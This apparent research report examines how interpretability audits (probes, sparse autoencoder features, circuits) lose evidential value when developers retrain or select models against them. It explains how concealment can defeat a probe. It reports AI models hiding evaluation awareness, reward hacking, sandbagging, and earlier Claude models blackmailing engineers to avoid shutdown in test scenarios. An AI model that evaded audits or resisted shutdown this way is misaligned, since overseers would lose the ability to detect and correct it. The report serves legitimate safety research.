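# How well different kinds of interpretability audit evidence hold up when AI models are selected or retrained against them

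## What an interpretability audit reads, and how selection enters

In an interpretability audit, auditors examine the inside of a trained AI model for signs of reasoning or goals that its developers do not want. In ordinary testing, people give the model tasks and judge its answers, but a model can do well simply because it has learned to recognise tests. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among the main limits of such testing. Examining the model's internals could partly address it. But developers usually audit repeatedly, discarding or changing models until the audit finds nothing. That result may then be much weaker evidence than it seems that the final model is free of unwanted reasoning or goals.

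The models are neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps determined by numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how bad the output is (the loss) or how good (the reward), and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss or raises the reward. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, change from one input to the next.

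Nobody writes down the procedure a model learns in training. Developers design the training, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone with access to the model can record its activations, but these are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader until interpretability tools turn them into something a person can judge. One recent tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turns them into plain sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it in the pre-release audit of the AI company Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases, which someone reading only the transcripts would have missed, where the model took itself to be in an evaluation without ever writing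 so.

A clean result means that an audit found no sign of the problem it was looking for. This is a narrower claim than "this model is safe". In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which included interpretability among several parts, found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals at odds with the developers' intentions. From this, Anthropic ruled out such goals with high but not perfect confidence. It also said that the assessment was not comprehensive, and that a test built for another purpose had found mildly worrying behaviour that the assessment had not led it to expect. Anthropic did not think it understood the model's internal states well enough to reach a verdict by studying the model in isolation.

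Such results still influence decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases one of its main claims, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is unlikely, on the alignment assessment. If the model does have such misalignment, the assessment's clean result is a false negative.

### Four kinds of signal

Suppose a car maker runs an assistant that answers owners' questions. The assistant has a test report showing that a brake part failed, but when an owner asks whether the part passed its tests, it says yes. Someone who sees only the assistant's behavior can't tell whether it misread the report or deceived the owner, meaning that it had the right answer available internally and gave the wrong one anyway.

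The least compute-intensive way to tell them apart is a probe, a small classifier, often linear, that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled honest or deceptive, then find a coefficient for each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. For the brake answer, the probe gives a score, say 0.04 on a scale from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive), and the auditors treat anything below a chosen threshold as clean. Probes take so little compute that they can run all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that work in real time and at scale to detect reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by cheating at the task. Barez and colleagues explain that a probe shows only that some information can be decoded from the activations. A further experiment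 is needed to find out whether the model uses that information.

A probe finds only the property it was trained to detect, whereas sparse dictionary features are learned without anyone choosing the properties in advance. Researchers train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each set of a model's activations from a few directions in a learned dictionary that can contain millions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the activations that can be present more or less strongly, and each direction in the dictionary is a feature. People or other models then name each feature based on what activates it.

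The auditors of the brake assistant would get a list of features, such as "vehicle parts", "failed test" and "reassuring tone", with a strength for each. They would call the list clean if nothing on it suggested deceit. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports features that include "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", so an auditor has some idea what to look for. However, the names are interpretations, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

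A circuit-level explanation adds an account of which internal parts cause a behaviour and how they connect. Researchers test this account by intervening on those parts. For the brake answer, it might trace a path from the words of the test report to a component that represents the failure, then to a component that blocks this information when the reader is a customer, and then to the word "yes". Researchers would switch off the blocking component and see whether the answer changes to "no". A clean result would be a path with no such block, for instance one where the assistant misread the report at the start and never registered the failure. However, Barez and colleagues note that a circuit may capture only a subset of the computation behind a behaviour, and that most current methods explain the choice of a single token (a word or part of a word).

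A full mechanistic account is a readable description of a model's computation that reproduces the model's behaviour within a stated error on every input in a stated range. The result would be clean if no step in the description makes the assistant assert what it represents as false, whatever an owner asks. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, pictured this as compiling in reverse, from network back to code. In this view, the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but people could understand it and it would be faithful to the model. Hubinger noted that the post was his own reading of Olah and might not match what Olah believed.

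No developer has a full account of a large language model. The nearest examples are toy cases, such as a small network that learned to do clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms, a method nobody had given it and that researchers worked out only afterwards. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediately practical work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic away from a long-term agenda of fully understanding models. This report therefore includes the full account in its comparison as an aim, and the evidence about it is mostly argument.

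Kinds of audit evidence differ in how many separate claims about the model they contain. A probe reading contains one, and a feature list contains perhaps dozens for each input. A circuit-level explanation covers which parts matter, how they connect and what happens on each intervention, and a full account includes a claim about every input in its range. This order also runs roughly from correlation to cause. It doesn't measure accuracy, and one well-made score is more useful than a long list of features with the wrong names. The number of claims matters because each one has to look innocent for an unsound model to get a clean result. That may make the richer signals harder for an unsound model to satisfy, but it may not if auditors only ever act on a small part of what the signal contains.

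### What a clean result is worth

The evidential value of a clean result is a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the result is from a sound model, one without the problem, than from an unsound one. Matt MacDermott uses convenient figures in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). There, 90% of sound models pass the test and 10% of unsound ones pass too, which gives

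0.90 / 0.10 = 9

so that a pass multiplies the odds that the model is sound by nine. At a ratio of 1 the audit might as well not have happened. Below 1, a clean result is a reason for suspicion.

Both percentages describe the population of models that a given way of training would produce. If the training changes, the percentages can change too, even if the auditors use the same tool and threshold. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes each probability in the formula conditional on the training process. An audit's makers therefore can't measure its likelihood ratio once and assume it holds for every training process.

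### How selection enters

Selection pressure is any process that makes models with clean results more likely to be kept or produced. Olah's early case for interpretability, as Hubinger describes it, included a mild version. Before deployment, developers examine the finished model with every interpretability tool they have, and if it has learned the wrong thing, they discard it and try again. Olah's team practised for this with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example to classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to identify the alteration from the network's internals without looking at its errors. Hubinger says this approach works as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

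In discard and resample, developers throw out a model that fails the audit and train another without using the details of the failure. They use the audit only to choose among finished models. MacDermott defends this use of a test with a story about two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to walk past looks up the translation. The test is the same, but only Alice's version works, because her passers-by had no chance to prepare. An audit that developers hold back until the end of training is like Alice's test, provided that its earlier verdicts haven't shaped the current model in any way.

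That proviso is expensive. The reply to MacDermott supposes that each training run costs $10 billion, and predicts that organisations would discard several at most before abandoning the approach. The obvious way to save money is retraining until clean, which means keeping the flagged model, changing it and auditing it again until nothing is flagged. Here the people who train the model make the changes, and they know what the audit found. They might add examples of honest answers about brake parts, or alter the reward, and then have the assistant audited again.

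A flagged model can later pass an audit because the problem was repaired, or because it was concealed, meaning that the problem remains but the audit's reading has changed. Concealment can be unintentional, the result of an honest attempt at a fix. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined methods of "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The parallel with auditing is loose, because these methods aimed to lower scores on a knowledge test, not to satisfy an interpretability audit.

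The remaining route is training on the score, which means putting the audit's output into the loss or reward that updates the model. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights at every step, without a person choosing the changes. If a probe's deception score is part of the loss, training favors changes that lower the score, whether they make the model less deceptive or only hide its deception from the probe. Olah's case included this use as a way to reward a model for its reasoning and not only its answers, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah also warned that the model might end up only looking transparent. Researchers still disagree about whether developers should ever train on the score.

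In practice the routes overlap. MacDermott concedes that in ordinary machine learning people choose their next attempt partly based on how earlier ones scored, so a team that thinks it is discarding and resampling is already some way towards retraining until clean. Monitoring during training can have the same effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's testing, has a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training. Such monitoring becomes selection only when somebody changes the training because of what they read.

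A penalty on visible misbehaviour may also act as selection, even if the loss contains no audit score. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), misaligned patterns that arise late in training would likely show some detectable signs, which training would penalise or monitoring would catch. To the extent that the penalty conceals misalignment instead of repairing it, the patterns that survive are those that showed no signs.

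According to Anthropic's February report, the company took the precaution of keeping the data and test scenarios from its alignment assessment out of training, and it did not train on any examples of the most serious sabotage behaviours it tests for. It acknowledged that evaluations closely resembling the training environments would be worse at predicting how the model behaves in new situations, and cited Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In MacDermott's version, people notice that most models that pass a test are sound, so they try to get models to pass, but the share of sound models they get is often no higher than it would have been without the test.

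A lower likelihood ratio does not by itself mean a worse model. The reply to MacDermott stresses that training on a test can also raise the share of sound models, and that this gain may outweigh what the test loses as evidence. How far a clean result still separates sound models from unsound ones is a question of its own. For a kind of signal *s* and an amount of selection *k*, the quantity at issue is

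LR(*s*, *k*) = P(clean on *s* | sound model, *k*) / P(clean on *s* | unsound model, *k*)

and the question is for which of the four kinds of signal it falls fastest as *k* grows.

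## Why a clean result means less after selection

In a 2025 post, MacDermott uses one imaginary test in two ways to show how selection can weaken a clean result. Developers have a list of training ideas, and an idea picked at random produces an unsound model 90% of the time. They use the test with a likelihood ratio of 9, which 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound models pass. The test is easy to circumvent, in the sense that any unsound model that fails it has weights very close to those of an unsound model that passes.

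### One test, two uses

Under discard and resample, the developers save the test for the end of training and pick a fresh random idea after each failure. Of 100 models trained this way, about 10 would be sound and 90 unsound. Nine of the sound ones would pass, and so would nine of the unsound ones:

P(sound | clean) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

In odds, the starting point is 1 to 9, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives 1 to 1.

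Repeating the process doesn't change the answer. Each attempt has a 9% chance of producing a sound model that passes, a 9% chance of producing an unsound model that passes, and an 82% chance of sending the developers back to the start. The chance that the model they finally keep is sound is therefore

0.09 + (0.82 × 0.09) + (0.82² × 0.09) + … = 0.09 / (1 − 0.82) = 50%

The developers need 5.6 attempts on average to get a model that passes, but a discarded model doesn't affect the next one. The model they keep is therefore a random draw from the models that pass, which is the population Bayes' rule describes.

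Now suppose the developers train on the score instead, by adding a penalty to the loss for failing the test. Training that would have ended at an unsound, failing model can now end at its unsound, passing neighbour. That takes only a small change in the weights, whereas becoming sound may take a large one. If this happens every time, and the sound models all pass too, then

P(sound | clean) = (0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1) = 10%

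which is the share of sound models the developers would have had without any test. Anyone who still expected 50% would be relying on a 10% pass rate for unsound models that came from models nobody had trained to pass.

The 50% follows from the set-up, but MacDermott admits that the 10% is only the likely result, because nobody can be sure how a penalty will change the course of training.

Holding a test back preserves its value, but that value may be small. In MacDermott's weaker case, only 1% of models are sound, and a sound model is twice as likely to pass as an unsound one. Passing raises the odds that a model is sound from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. Even with the better test, which a sound model is nine times as likely to pass, the chance would be only about 8% at that base rate. MacDermott was arguing against the view that developers who detect misalignment must either pause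 AI development or train against the detector. Discarding the model is a third option, but not a very good one if sound models are this rare.

### Training ideas that fail together

The 50% also assumes that each training idea has an independent 10% chance of working. In a comment on the post, David Matolcsi pointed out that the ideas are more likely to succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy, in which case many work, or hard, in which case almost none do. MacDermott agreed that discarding helps only where some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that everything would work even if alignment were easy.

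The objection is stronger than this exchange suggests. Suppose, to use invented figures, there is a one-in-eight chance that alignment is easy and 80% of ideas work, and a seven-in-eight chance that it is hard and none do. A random idea still works 10% of the time overall, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being sound. But every failure is also evidence that alignment is hard. If the developers have already discarded one model, the next has only a 23% chance of being sound if it passes. After two discards the chance is 8%, and after three it is 2%.

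Developers who keep training models until one passes the test end up with a sound model about 12% of the time, which is hardly better than not testing at all. If alignment is hard, every model they train is unsound, but one in ten passes anyway, so developers who keep going long enough are certain to get a false clean result. The test's likelihood ratio is still 9, but the odds that a model is sound before it is tested have fallen sharply. To interpret a published clean result, readers therefore need to know how many models the developer discarded before getting it.

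### Developers who learn from failures

Real developers also don't pick their next idea at random. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a plan for the first AI systems with roughly human-expert abilities. Developers would audit the model at several points during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, using interpretability alongside other methods. If they found a warning sign, they would quickly look for an approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, and try again with what they had learned. They would repeat this until the warning signs stopped, or change plans if the model kept failing in the same way. The essay's hypothesis is that the process will probably end after fairly few rounds, and that a model that completes it is very likely to be aligned.

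Learning from failures should make the second training idea better than a random one, but it also lets the audit's results influence the next model, which they didn't do in MacDermott's calculation. Anthropic acknowledges that every round of the loop applies some selection pressure, and that a model which passes only after many rounds may have been selected for evading the audits. According to the essay, it is plausible that developers with excellent versions of all the proposed methods could go through thousands of rounds without much harm, while a handful could be too many with only two or three methods and bad luck. That range is too wide to provide a working limit, and any estimate, as the essay acknowledges, depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

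Researchers in ordinary machine learning also learn from earlier attempts, and MacDermott argues that in practice this spoils a validation score, which is measured on examples kept out of training, far less than training on that score would. That is some reassurance, but the experience comes from tasks like image classification, where the score measures almost exactly what people want, whereas an audit reading is only a stand-in for soundness.

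### When training on a test can be right

A forum user, dil leik og, objected that holding a test back is not neutral either. Ordinary training may already push models towards passing or failing, and there is nothing special about the amount of pressure that happens to be there at the start. The reply to MacDermott puts the trade-off between a weaker test and more sound models in one line:

odds(sound | clean, training) = likelihood ratio(training) × odds(sound | training)

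In MacDermott's example, training on the test cuts the ratio from 9 to 1. To make up for this, it would have to raise the odds of a sound model ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, so that half of all models came out sound instead of a tenth. That is a large increase, but training on the test is cheaper. At the $10 billion per run assumed in the reply, discarding and resampling would cost about $56 billion on average to get a model that passes, whereas almost any model trained on the test passes at the first attempt.

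The reply suggests that asking a model whether it is aligned might be a test worth training on. A very capable model can lie, so its answer at the end of training is almost worthless as evidence. Early in training, though, the model may be too weak to keep up a false answer, and training on its answers at that stage might shape its values before they become hard to change. If so, more of the developers' models would be aligned, even though the developers could learn almost nothing from the test by the end.

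The reply also disputes how much follows from passing and failing models being close together. Suppose failing adds one unit of loss. If the rest of the loss is ten units lower for unsound models that fail than for unsound models that pass, the penalty makes little difference. It matters most when the rest of the loss is nearly the same for both.

Other tests do harm when developers train on them. One example is a test that rewards a model for confessing to very few mistakes. A mostly sound model with some small faults will confess to them, while an unsound one can pass by never admitting anything. Training on this test could reduce the share of sound models. It could also push the likelihood ratio below 1, in which case developers would do better to keep the first model they trained than to wait for one that passes. When a test is good but nobody knows how to turn it into a training method,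 the reply recommends using it on throwaway runs to identify bad training ideas and drop them before the run that matters.

### A small model of retraining until clean

Retraining a model until its audit is clean falls somewhere between discarding flagged models and training on the audit score, and neither of MacDermott's calculations covers it. The following example and its figures were invented for this report. Half of all new models are unsound. The audit misses 10% of the unsound ones and never flags a sound one. Developers change each flagged model and audit it again. In each round, the change repairs the model with probability *r* and conceals the problem with probability *h*. Otherwise the model stays flagged and goes into another round.

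A flagged model can end up concealed in the first round, or stay flagged once and end up concealed in the second, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

h + (1 − r − h)h + (1 − r − h)²h + … = h / (h + r)

In a batch of 1,000 new models, all 500 sound ones would pass. The audit would flag 450 of the 500 unsound ones and pass the other 50. If the developers kept only the models that passed the first time, 50 out of 550 would be unsound, or 9%.

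Suppose they retrain the other 450 instead, with *r* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.1. A quarter of the 450, about 112, end up concealed. All 1,000 models now pass, and about 162 of them (16%) are unsound. If *r* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.3, three quarters of the flagged models end up concealed, and 39% of the 1,000 are unsound.

The table shows the intermediate stages. The likelihood ratio in each row compares the models that are sound at that stage with those that are unsound then.

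| Rounds of retraining | Unsound share of clean models (*r* = 0.3, *h* = 0.1) | Likelihood ratio | Unsound share of clean models (*r* = 0.1, *h* = 0.3) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 10 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 | 13% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 15% | 2.3 | 32% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.7 | 35% | 1.3 |
| Until all are clean | 16% | 1 | 39% | 1 |

The likelihood ratio eventually falls to 1 in both cases, because an audit that every model passes can't distinguish sound models from unsound ones. Even where repair is three times as common as concealment, the ratio falls from 10 to 3.8 in one round. Repair contributes to this fall by removing unsound models from the flagged group, so the unsound models that remain are increasingly the ones the audit misses. Retraining still improves the models overall, reducing the unsound share from 50% to 39% even in the worse case.

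Discarding the models that failed would still have done better in both cases, leaving 9% of the passing models unsound. A model that passes the first time is ten times as likely to be sound as unsound, so adding retrained models lowers the unsound share only if their own odds of being sound are better than ten to one. Retraining therefore beats discarding here only if it is more than ten times as likely to repair a flaw as to conceal it.

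In this model, small changes are no safer than big ones if the developers keep going until everything passes. With *r* = 0.03 and *h* = 0.01, the process takes ten times as long but still ends at 16%, because the final share depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A more accurate audit doesn't help much either. If it missed 5% of unsound models at first instead of 10%, the unsound share among first-time passes would drop from 9% to 5%, but the share after retraining would only drop from 16% to 14% in one case and from 39% to 38% in the other. A tool's accuracy on models that nobody has retrained against it is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its clean results will be after retraining.

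The model leaves a lot out, most obviously by keeping *r* and *h* the same in every round. In practice the easy repairs would probably happen first, so concealment would be more common in later rounds and 16% would be too optimistic. Developers can also raise *r* by finding out what went wrong. *Putting up Bumpers* recommends that they learn enough to treat the cause of the misalignment and not just mask its first symptoms. They might read the training logs, look through the training data, test several saved versions of the AI model, or run small experiments. In easy cases, they could fix the problem by redesigning one faulty reward. But in Anthropic's own early example, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, and changes to fine-tuning only partially mitigated it.

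### Telling repair from a lost signal

Developers can't tell from the audit record alone which version of the model describes their situation. In both versions, 40% of the flagged models turn clean in each round, so the number still flagged falls from 450 to 270, 162 and then 97 whether most of the changes are repairs or concealments. This makes trial and error unreliable. Engineers usually improve a method by checking whether the last change worked, but here the check gives the same result whether the problem is gone or the signal has stopped working.

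Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls a closely related problem the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who had great success while the sport was cracking down on performance-enhancing drugs. The problem is telling whether developers made an AI safe or made it good at hiding dangerous actions. Concealment in an audit needn't be that deliberate.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated safety training after failures can overfit a model to the evaluations that found them, and may teach it to hide its misalignment. They propose doing some of the iteration before training, by having an AI read the training data and forecast which failures the data will cause. Their best forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a balanced set of questions where guessing would score 50%. Forecasts with that accuracy are useful as an early signal but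 too weak to replace an audit.

A second measurement that played no part in the changes is a better way to tell repair from concealment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the second measurement disagreed with the first. The tests were behavioural and used no interpretability tools, but the inference is the same. Earlier Claude models, placed in fictional dilemmas, had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant declined the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 such answers reduced misaligned behaviour on the test from 22% to only 15%. Answers that also reasoned about ethics reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

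Training on scenarios so close to the test nearly eliminated misalignment on that test, but did not reduce it on the automated audits that the researchers had held out. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model much less misaligned in general. For example, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on these scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training data.

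The same researchers then tried conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. They matched the 1% result with about 3 million tokens of these conversations, compared with about 85 million in the larger set of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on an older version of the broader alignment assessment. Two models could therefore have nearly the same score on the first test but differ in how much of the problem remained, which only the broader assessment showed.

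Training against a test can turn out better than it did in the blackmail scenarios. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods to improve several safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, the best methods reduced the targeted failures, and the improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark and to multi-turn behavioural audits. This is good evidence of repair, as long as the held-out tests don't miss the same failures as the tests the agents were optimising for. The result also means that *h* and *r* depend on the test, the problem and the change that developers make.

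How well an interpretability signal holds up depends on how much a model has to change to alter the reading, compared with how much it has to change to lose the problem. MacDermott assumes that unsound models that pass are always close by, which amounts to making *h* much larger than *r*. That may be about right for a probe on the brake assistant. If the probe reads a single direction in the activations, a small shift in how the network represents deception could bring the score below the threshold without making the assistant any less deceptive. If the auditors instead check the whole path from the test report to the answer, concealment would require rearranging more of the network, and repair might become the easier change.

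How hard the problem is to remove matters just as much. If a bad habit earns no reward in training, retraining against even a fragile probe may remove the habit before the probe stops working. Reward hacking does earn reward, which the model would lose by stopping but keep by hiding the hacking, so the same probe could fail quickly. A signal that survives retraining against one problem may therefore not survive retraining against another.

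## Four forms of Goodhart's law in audit readings

Selection can produce false clean results in several ways, including concealment. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four forms of it. In an audit, the goal is a sound model and the proxy is the audit's reading.

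*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first proposed the four forms, illustrates them with height and basketball. Tall people tend to be better players, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is 6′3″ (regressional). The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces and would have struggled to play at all (extremal). Playing basketball doesn't make people taller (causal). If teams pick players by height, aspiring players may lie about theirs (adversarial).

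Choosing among finished models is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects, so they can occur even under discard and resample. Causal effects require someone to change the model, as in retraining until clean or training on the score. Adversarial effects require another party with its own goals, and in an audit that party could be the model.

### Regressional: selecting the noise along with the truth

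Suppose soundness is a matter of degree, and that an audit's reading is a model's true score plus some random noise. Models with very high readings will tend to have high true scores, but they will also tend to have had lucky noise. If the noise is independent of the truth and averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the truth is a straight-line function of the reading. The slope of that line is the covariance of truth and reading divided by the variance of the reading. Independent noise adds nothing to the covariance, which is therefore just var(truth), but it does add to the variance of the reading. This gives

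expected truth = average + (reading − average) × var(truth) / (var(truth) + var(noise))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this formula and shows that it also holds approximately for other kinds of noise if the noise stays within a narrow range and the true value is normally distributed.

Suppose true scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The variances are 100 and 25, so the shrinkage factor is 100/125 = 0.8, and a model with a reading of 75 has an expected true score of 70. The chance that its true score is below 65 is about 13%, but someone who took the reading at face value would put it at 2%.

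The model with the highest reading is still the best choice here. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. MacDermott's discard-and-resample calculation was a correction of this kind.

Noise is probably worst for probes, since a clean result from a probe can rest on a single number. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect falsification by AI agents, using one model's activations as it replayed another model's recorded work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen deceptive case outscores a randomly chosen neutral one about 98% of the time. But with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. If these rates applied to whole audits, the likelihood ratio of a clean result would be 0.98/0.432, or about 2.3, at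 the first threshold and only 1.2 at the second. The conversion is rough because the false alarms are per turn and the detections per run, but it shows that a clean result can be weak evidence even when the AUROC is excellent and nobody has selected against the probe.

Some of the imprecision in sparse dictionary features is in their labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found a collision rate of 82.1% in a set of labels written by human experts, with the same label often describing many different features. An auditor who reads a harmless label may therefore not know which feature it refers to.

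A more accurate tool reduces regressional effects. If developers have a second measure whose errors are independent of the first measure's, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using one to choose and the other to estimate the true value.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The shrinkage formula depends on large errors being extremely rare. Normal distributions fall off very fast. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that less than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the average are also at least five above it. A very high reading is therefore most likely to come from a fairly high true value plus a fairly high error. Heavy-tailed distributions fall off more slowly than any exponential curve, so if the error is heavy-tailed, a very high reading is more likely to come from one huge error.

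*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses selection that keeps only cases with readings above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. It assumes that the true value and the error are independent. If the error has a heavy tail (strictly, a slightly stronger property called subexponentiality), and the true value's tail is lighter by more than a linear factor, the expected true value of the selected cases approaches the average of the whole population. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than every exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected cases grows without limit.

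In an invented example of this effect, true scores again average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The tool reads 999 in every 1,000 models perfectly and reads the remaining one 50 points too high.

| Lowest reading kept | Share of kept models on which the tool failed | Average true score of kept models |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6% | 65 |
| 70 | 4% | 73 |
| 80 | 42% | 69 |
| 90 | 96% | 54 |

Requiring a higher reading helps at first and then makes things worse, because models that really score 90 are rarer than failures of the tool. (An error that can't exceed 50 points isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it has much the same effect over this range.) Only about one model in 430 reads above 80, so developers are unlikely to find one among a handful of expensive training runs, but they could by searching through thousands of cheap fine-tuned variants.

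The theorems also cover training with a KL penalty, a term that keeps a model's outputs statistically close to those of a reference model. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it. It can do this by very rarely producing an output whose reward is far too high. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful.

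It isn't clear that audit readings have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. A probe whose output runs from 0 to 1 can't have unbounded errors, so for such a probe the theorems are at most a guide to what rare, large failures can do.

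Independence is the more doubtful assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that it seems to be violated in practice, and that unbiased, light-tailed errors can still spoil selection if they are larger for ordinary cases than for excellent ones. The highest readings then come from ordinary cases with large errors in their favour. A reviewer of the paper found independence implausible for a different reason. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans, and the error there would be nothing like random noise. The paper set out to study the regressional form, but the reviewer's example is of the extremal form.

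### Extremal: models unlike those the tool learned from

In the extremal form, people learn how the reading relates to the truth on ordinary models, but selection then leads to unusual models where the relationship is different. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. The tool may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

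Suppose a deception probe for the brake assistant was trained on examples of outright lies. If developers keep the models with the lowest deception scores, they may end up with one that misleads owners by leaving things out. The probe wasn't trained to detect omissions, so a very low score could mean that the model is honest or that it deceives in a way the training examples didn't cover.

Existing probes generalise unevenly. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in one Llama model and tested them on other kinds of deception. The AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading task but only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms (0.5 is chance). Restricting the probe to a better-chosen part of the activations raised the sandbagging AUROC to 0.662.

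A probe can also do much worse than chance. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, had language models play a game in which they were supposed to tell a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and give a rival the opposite answer. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish "the true bit" from "the answer the model is supposed to give", because in those conversations the two are always the same. With a model that lied to rivals every time, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival conversations, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, and more varied ones, and the prompt stated the secret bit, which makes the truth unusually easy to find. The result still matters for audits, because an auditor who tested the first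 probe only on honest conversations would have found no fault in it.

The best evidence of how hard selection affects a learned score comes from reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. The true score rose at first and later fell. Purely regressional noise like that in the formula can't produce a fall, and the researchers expect that extremal effects were mainly responsible.

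Circuit-level explanations are also vulnerable if researchers test a path on one set of inputs and the model uses a different path on others. A full mechanistic account would protect against this only within its stated range.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing options with high readings, but not so high that they come from a drastically different domain. Developers can also retrain the audit tool as the models change. Gao and colleagues calculate, under some simplifying assumptions, that refreshing a reward model during training would reduce the later fall in the true score but would not reduce regressional effects. Refreshing a probe for an audit, however, requires labelled examples of the new kind of deception, and auditors who had those would already have found the problem.

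### Causal: changing the reading and nothing else

Sometimes a reading correlates with a problem without helping to cause it, so changing the reading leaves the problem in place. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example, a teacher alters students' grades, which doesn't change what the students have learned. The brake assistant's probe would have this weakness if it read a direction that is present whenever the assistant deceives an owner but is ignored by the rest of the network.

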